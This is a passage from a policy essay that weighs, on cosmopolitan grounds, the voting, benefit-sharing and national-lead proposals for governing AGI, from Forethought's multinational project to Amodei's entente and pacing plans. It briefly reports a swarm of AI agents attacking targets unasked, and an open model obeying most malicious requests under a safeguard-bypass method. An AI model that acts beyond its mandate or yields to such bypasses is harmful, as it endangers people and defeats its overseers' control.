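With fixed votes, A still outvotes everyone else although it has only a sixth of the people, and each of its citizens has nearly ten times the voting weight of one of B's. With a recount, B governs alone, which is the takeover MacAskill and Hadshar fear. One compromise would be to recount regularly but cap the growth credited to any country at 1% a year. A would then have about 50 votes, just short of a majority, while B would have 40 and C 10.

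MacAskill and Hadshar answer that the whole arrangement is temporary, so the drift matters much less if the renegotiation happens on time. In the detailed plan, however, votes are far out of proportion to population on the first day. The United States has about 45% of the founders' combined population and 78% of their votes.

### Whether America would refuse

MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons for not letting the whole world govern the project, and they regard feasibility as the least controversial. Global control would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. If campaigners pushed hard for it, the United States might reject any shared project and build AGI alone.

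American opinion supports this prediction. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They asked some respondents about a world government without further details, and others about one that would be democratic, focus on global issues such as climate change, or both. With countries weighted equally, the version without details did not win a majority. The more specific versions won clear majorities overall, but none won a majority in the United States.

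A cosmopolitan can accept the prediction, and even settle for the coalition on that basis, but still object that it denies most people what they are owed. MacAskill himself calls his group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

But the prediction may also count against his plan. A government that won't share control with India may not want Germany and New Zealand to be able to switch off its data centers either. MacAskill thinks governments will behave very differently once they believe AGI is close, and that America's allies could then threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. If the allies had that much leverage, they could use some of it to get better terms for countries outside the coalition.

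### Eight orders of magnitude and one more

Forethought also argues that including everyone would add little. Moving from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude. Expanding from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. By this measure, avoiding autocracy matters far more than extending a coalition of democracies to the whole world.

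The nine founders have about 770 million people, so the last step adds some 7.5 billion and multiplies the number of people included by a little under 11. On this scale, that is worth about as much as replacing a dictator with a committee of eleven. Someone who believes that people count equally cannot accept the scale as a measure of people's claims, because it gives each added person less weight than the one before.

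MacAskill and Hadshar would reply that they are measuring moral diversity. They want people with many different views in charge, so that at least some of the decision-makers are thoughtful and the different sides can compromise. The thirty-millionth Canadian probably adds few opinions that the first million lacked, so it makes sense for each additional person to add less diversity than the last.

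The number of people included is a poor measure of diversity, though. A thousand people chosen by lottery from the whole world would score only three orders of magnitude, but they would probably hold a wider range of views than 770 million people in nine rich countries. Almost all the world's Hindus and the great majority of its Muslims live outside those countries. Under the all-affected principle, a Bolivian farmer would also be entitled to a say even if somebody in Toronto shared all her opinions.

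MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that future people, animals and digital minds, who make up most of the beings that matter morally, would have no vote under either arrangement. But living people outside the coalition, such as Indonesians, could be given one.

### What the survey found

Their most controversial argument is that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. They say that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the eight countries they consider most likely to join an AGI project.

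The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, conducted the survey in 2023. Its report *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a much lower summary figure than 64%. A median of 31% across the 24 countries approved of at least one of the two systems, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it would account for more than half of that figure.

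Weighting by population is reasonable if everyone in the world has an equal vote, but if each country had one vote, the median would be a better guide, and the contrast would nearly disappear. Pew's full report, *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024), gives each country's approval of a strong leader whom neither parliament nor the courts can restrain. The median is 26% for all 24 countries and 23% for the eight likely members. Approval is higher in South Korea (35%), Japan (33%) and Britain (31%) than in Argentina (27%), Spain (17%) and Sweden (5%), which would not be founders.

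Many people approved of both a strong leader and representative democracy. In India, 67% approved of the first and 79% of the second, so at least 46% approved of both. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country proposed replacing it with a nondemocratic system.

Pew also asked people only about their own countries. An Indian who wants a strong prime minister in Delhi may be especially unwilling to accept a strong ruler in Washington. Ghassim and Pauli found that people in less free countries were more favorable to world government than people in freer ones, and that describing it as democratic raised support. A summary by Oxford's politics department lists China, Egypt and Russia among the supportive countries. Supporting a hypothetical government commits respondents to nothing, but their answers give little sign that they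 want a world dictatorship.

MacAskill and Hadshar could reply that people who let a leader ignore the courts at home might also let a world leader do so, especially one from their own country. That worry is fair, but a ban on appointing rulers whom later voters can't remove could address it. The ban would also protect people outside the coalition from voters inside it, about a quarter of whom approve of a strong leader themselves.

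### Promises to everyone else

Forethought wants the project to give countries outside it major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Under MacAskill's detailed plan, countries that stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, could trade in AI products, and would share the reserved 10% of the equity, half divided equally among countries and half by population. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

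If every UN member qualified, Malawi would get about 0.04% of the project. An American's share would be more than 80 times as large as a Malawian's, although the United States would have paid for its stake. Malawi's share could still be worth more than $100,000 a year for each Malawian if the project earned $6 quadrillion a year, the world output that Bostrom and his colleagues used to calculate the cost of a basic income for everyone.

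The free share would not give a country any influence. A country needs more than 1% of the investment to sit on the board, and even India's free share would be only about 0.9%. India could afford to buy more, but Malawi probably could not.

The promise about sovereignty is weaker still, because only the founders control the switches. Forethought's main reason for treating outsiders generously is that frightened outsiders might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack the data centers. That reason holds only while outsiders can do these things, and MacAskill and Hadshar think the project might soon be able to disarm everyone else.

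They could answer that the founders would restrain one another. If the United States broke its promise to Malawi, Germany could shut down the machines. But Germany would lose its own benefits by doing so, and might decide that protecting Malawi was not worth the loss. A better answer is to write the promise into the AI's constitution, so that the system would refuse to help overpower Malawi. Changing what the AI obeys is a major decision and would need the agreement of six founders. Malawians would be safer with this protection, but six foreign governments could still remove it without asking them.

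Outsiders could also hold switches that stop the project, but only if several of them act together, like the keys in Bostrom's plan for an internationally owned company. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, but that does not explain why Ghana or Uruguay should have none. MacAskill also did not choose the founding members simply for being democratic. He left out Taiwan, a democracy that makes the most advanced chips, partly so that China would be more willing to join. A bad government could also do less harm with a switch than with a vote, because a switch cannot direct the project.

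## Leading without dominating: the entente strategy and rooted cosmopolitanism

Democracies could also lead the world in AI together without sharing a single project. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would by itself help democracy more than dictatorship, so he wanted democracies to get ahead. A cosmopolitan might have no objection if they could do so without dominating everyone else.

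### The entente

*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) quotes at length a plan that it says Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips and quickly build more powerful AI, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. AI would give the coalition "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

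As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than fighting "a superior foe". Amodei thought this might, at best, produce an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei asks only for a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". But the last step of his strategy is for adversaries to give up competing, which works only if they expect to lose a war, and China has nuclear weapons. A coalition that could make China give up would have something close to a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense.

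Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the entente would start a suicide race rather than an arms race. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose as soon as either one builds AGI. He expects both to lose because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks that if the democracies race, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

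A commenter on Tegmark's post thought the main disagreement was over whether loss of control is a bigger danger than permanent dictatorship. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of disaster from AI at 5% to 25%, and the chance of permanent dictatorship, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50% to 75%. Suppose that a good future is worth 1, lasting dictatorship 0.2 and loss of control 0, and that racing prevents dictatorship while holding back prevents loss of control. With a 25% risk of losing control, racing is worth 0.75. With a 50% risk of dictatorship, holding back is worth 0.6. Racing is therefore better even on the guesses least favorable to it. At that 50% risk of dictatorship, holding back becomes better once the risk of losing control passes 40%, and Tegmark thinks the risk is much higher than that. Either assumption about what racing and holding back prevent could be wrong,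 though, since the democracies might race and lose, or China might lose control of its own AI while they held back.

Tegmark would rather go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs, such as driving cars. Under his proposal, companies could not release AGI, or perhaps even develop it, until they could quantify its safety, as makers of jet engines already do. He expects America and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following them. America and China would thus be guardians to Malawians, as they would under the draft treaty on superintelligence. Tegmark's main objection to AGI would also no longer apply once somebody learned to control it, and at that point one state could use it to dominate the others.

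### From scaling quickly to slowing down

Amodei has since changed his mind about speed, but he still wants democracies to stay ahead. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* again proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called the proposal "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

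By September, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because a China that pulled ahead could "militarily dominate democracies".

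The same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for laws to limit how fast AI may improve itself. *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. On 6 December Amodei went a little further, saying he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He thought the chance of China joining was "very low" but said "we should try", according to *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development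 if China does* (AsiaOne, 2026).

In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI mainly so that they could prevail. He still wants that, but he now also sees the lead as giving them time to be cautious.

### How far ahead America is

That stock is currently small. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The difference was already marginal in January for many everyday jobs, such as translation and routine programming, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, excerpted in QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026).

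America's lead in chips is much larger. Kahl estimated that American companies controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have stayed close partly by getting around American rules. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Chinese companies also train models on American chips in Southeast Asia, and copy American models by collecting huge numbers of their answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from stricter rules, but the prosecutions are publicly documented.

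Kahl doubts that either America or China will win outright. America might keep the most capable models while China puts slightly weaker ones into more factories and robots. Bauschard objects that "leading in AI" means little until someone specifies what the leader could do to the other side.

So America leads without dominating, because China can still compete and defend itself. Anthropic would like a longer lead, and thinks stricter controls might "lock in" an advantage of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Yet Amodei suggested that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, Anthropic wants between a third and two-thirds of the lead that would make a war that one-sided.

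### Loyalty within limits

Whether a cosmopolitan can accept any national lead depends partly on how strict their cosmopolitanism is. Samuel Scheffler distinguished extreme and moderate forms in *Conceptions of Cosmopolitanism* (1999). On the extreme view, special duties to compatriots need a justification in terms of everyone's equal interests, such as Goodin's lifeguard argument. On the moderate view, people can owe something to their compatriots simply because of the tie between them, but they also owe a good deal to everyone else, and neither duty cancels the other.

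In *Cosmopolitan Patriots* (1997), Kwame Anthony Appiah described his father as someone who lived by the moderate view. His father was a Ghanaian independence leader who loved his country and left his children a note reminding them that they were citizens of the world. Appiah's patriot is attached to his own home and glad that other people have different ones, an attitude often called rooted cosmopolitanism. He is also ashamed when his country does wrong. An American of this sort could be proud of American laboratories and ashamed if the government used their work to bully Ghana.

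In *Justice Without Borders* (2004), Kok-Chor Tan considers how far such loyalty may go. In a just society, people may use what is rightfully theirs to favor their friends and families. Tan thinks nations may likewise favor their own citizens, but only within rules that are fair to everyone in the world. Since the present rules are not fair, a rich country cannot excuse its advantages by saying that every nation is free to look after itself.

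Moderate cosmopolitanism allows a state to lead in AI as long as its lead leaves foreigners with what equal concern guarantees them. The arguments from welfare, human rights, democracy and freedom from domination suggest five conditions.

1. *No serious harm abroad.* The state may not endanger foreigners to get its lead or keep it. Even Nagel, who denies that justice extends across borders, would accept this.
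2. *Others can contest the lead.* Rivals must be able to catch up, and weaker countries must be able to resist. Europe and China, for instance, built navigation satellites of their own instead of relying on America's GPS.
3. *Others have access to the benefits.* People abroad must be able to get the medicines and tools that AI makes possible, on terms they can afford.
4. *The leader accepts outside checks.* Some body that the leader cannot simply dismiss must be able to inspect what it does and object.
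5. *The leader does not fix the world's institutions.* It may argue for the rules it prefers, but it may not use its lead to put them beyond change.

The remaining requirements depend on others being able to contest the lead, because nobody could hold an unchallenged leader to its promises. But a contestable lead is not enough, since two evenly matched powers could race recklessly and endanger everyone else.

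### Four ways of leading

The table gives a rough judgment of four policies under these conditions.

| Condition | The 2024 entente | Chip export controls | Openly released models | A lead used only for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm abroad | doubtful, because it means racing | mostly met | depends on the model | met, if the extra time makes AI safer |
| Others can contest the lead | fails if the plan succeeds | harder for China | easier for everyone | met, because the lead shrinks |
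| Access to the benefits | for supporters | depends on what else is for sale | met | met, but later |
| Outside checks | none proposed | weak | weak | possible |
| No fixing of institutions | fails in its hoped-for result | met | met | met, if the lead ends |

The entente strategy is weakest in the outcome Amodei most hopes for, an "eternal 1991." That would suit people who like the order of 1991, but if it really were eternal, nobody could revise it. Offering benefits in return for support is also a problem. A patient in a dictatorship did not choose her government's foreign policy, yet under the original plan she might lose access to a cure because her rulers refused to support the coalition. The 2026 version's condition for membership, that states not use AI to repress people, is easier to justify, but the patient would still be excluded.

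*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that Amodei judges states by whether they are autocratic, which concerns how they treat their own people, when foreigners need to know whether they are aggressive. A cosmopolitan cannot agree entirely, because Chinese people count too, and Amodei concedes that they are the most likely victims of Chinese repression. But the objection does show that being democratic is not enough to make a state safe for outsiders, since democracies have invaded other countries.

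Amodei does want democracies to limit themselves to uses of AI that do not make them more like autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. However, the restraints he suggests mostly protect democracies' own citizens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons while accepting a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. Soldiers defending Ukraine may well need such weapons. But people in Lagos would want to know who decides which foreigners are adversaries, and Amodei gives them no part in that decision.

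Export controls are easier to defend. Refusing to sell someone a chip does not usually harm them, and by Nozick's reasoning an inventor may keep an invention. The controls become harder to justify as they become more effective. Anthropic cites a study that found that, with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A government that wants to keep AI out of China's weapons programs could block the largest clusters and still let Chinese hospitals and universities rent smaller amounts of computing power, with inspections. It would have no reason to make that exception if its aim were to hold China permanently in second place.

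American controls also restrict companies in countries that never voted for them. A fairer system would let the Netherlands, South Korea and other suppliers help decide which sales to block and when to lift the restrictions. That would be a real check on Washington, but it would not be accountable to buyers in poor countries.

**Openly released models** largely reverse these strengths and weaknesses. Anyone who downloads one can keep using it, whatever Washington or Beijing later decides, and a Ghanaian company can adapt it without asking permission. But nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Some Chinese models have had weak safeguards to begin with. According to Anthropic, American government testers found that one version of DeepSeek's open R1 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for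 American models.

The conditions can conflict, because the access that protects Ghana from a dominant state may also help a criminal attack a Ghanaian bank. Where the possible harm is a pandemic, avoiding it should come before access, since no later sharing could make up for it. Access should come first if the model helps mainly with translation or homework. Companies could open each model only after defenders had used it for some months to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. This would reduce the danger but preserve the leader's advantage during those months.

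A lead used only to buy time for safety is the most attractive case, because the leader gives up the lead by using it. Suppose America is six months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month every month, so it catches up after a year. American labs take that year to make six months' worth of progress, which gives them six extra months for safety work. A two-year lead would buy two extra years.

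But a government needs a lead before it can use one, and a two-year lead may be long enough to dominate others. Outsiders cannot tell from the size of a lead whether its holder means to use it for safety or for conquest, so they need to see what the holder does with the time. Evaluators inside the laboratories, as Amodei proposes, could tell them, provided that some answered to foreign governments. Left to themselves, companies might call almost any delay a safety measure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race.

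### A lead that grows by itself

All these judgments assume that a modest lead stays modest, but it may grow if AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic argues that companies with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods, which make their lead in AI more durable. This feedback gets stronger as AI does more of the research. By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

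The danger arises even if the lead never gets longer. Suppose China follows the same path as America, always six months behind. The table shows how much more capable America's AI would be at different rates of progress.

| AI's ability doubles every | The leader's AI is more capable by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000 |

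AI ability can't be measured in units that double so neatly, and twice the ability does not mean twice the military strength. Still, a state could go from leading to dominating without any official deciding to do so. It might not know when this had happened, because AI is much harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Rivals might act before they knew either. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

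This is a serious objection to judging a lead by its present size, because a lead that is limited now can still grow into dominance. A government that can foresee this cannot excuse itself by saying that it never sought to dominate. It has to act beforehand to keep its lead within limits.

A leading government could promise now that it will never disarm other countries or overrule their governments, whatever its AI makes possible. Like the early pledges that Bostrom recommended, such a promise would require little sacrifice now, and it would give citizens and allies a standard to hold the government to. But other countries could not enforce it against a state that had already become dominant. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states make binding commitments, perhaps because people could build a promise into the AI systems that a state would have to use to break it.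 Until someone shows how to do that reliably, outsiders would be safer with something they can use themselves, such as a shutdown key, than with a promise.

Governments could also agree that sharing starts automatically when AI reaches a threshold. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a similar trigger for stopping work. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and whenever a model failed, its developer would pause the related research and notify the others, who would pause too. They would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. The same tests could trigger sharing. If a model became good enough at cyberattacks to threaten other countries, its owner would have to help those countries repair their software before using the model for anything else.

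A threshold measured in months would fail if AI were improving quickly. Suppose a treaty required America to share its AI once it was more than a year ahead. If AI ability doubled every month, America's systems could be about 4,000 times as capable as other countries' before it had to share anything. The threshold would have to depend on what a system can do to other countries, and someone other than its owner would have to test it. Sharing defenses is much safer than sharing the model, which could arm dozens of governments at once.

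Pacing is the most promising reply because it slows the feedback instead of managing the result. If a law kept AI's ability from doubling more than once every six months, a six-month lead could never mean more than a twofold advantage in ability. Amodei's proposed speed limit is a step in this direction, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The proposal would also let a government agency stop a company from training a model too capable for its safeguards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that they do not say who would enforce the limits.

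A speed limit on American companies alone would use up America's lead, though perhaps more slowly than if China's pace stayed the same. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the limit would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. Suppose that half of China's progress comes from copying American models. If America went at half speed, China would slow to three-quarters speed, and a six-month lead would last two years instead of one. *America First*, a post that makes a similar argument and admits it is speculative, suggests measuring how much each foreign model depends on American ones. Congress could use that measurement to estimate how long a speed limit could last before China caught up.

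Once China had caught up, though, its own AI could enter the same loop with nothing to restrain it. So pacing can keep a lead modest permanently only if both countries accept it. In return, America could relax its chip controls step by step as China accepted the same speed limit and inspectors. Amodei instead wants to seek coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which would mean asking China to accept both a slower pace and second place.
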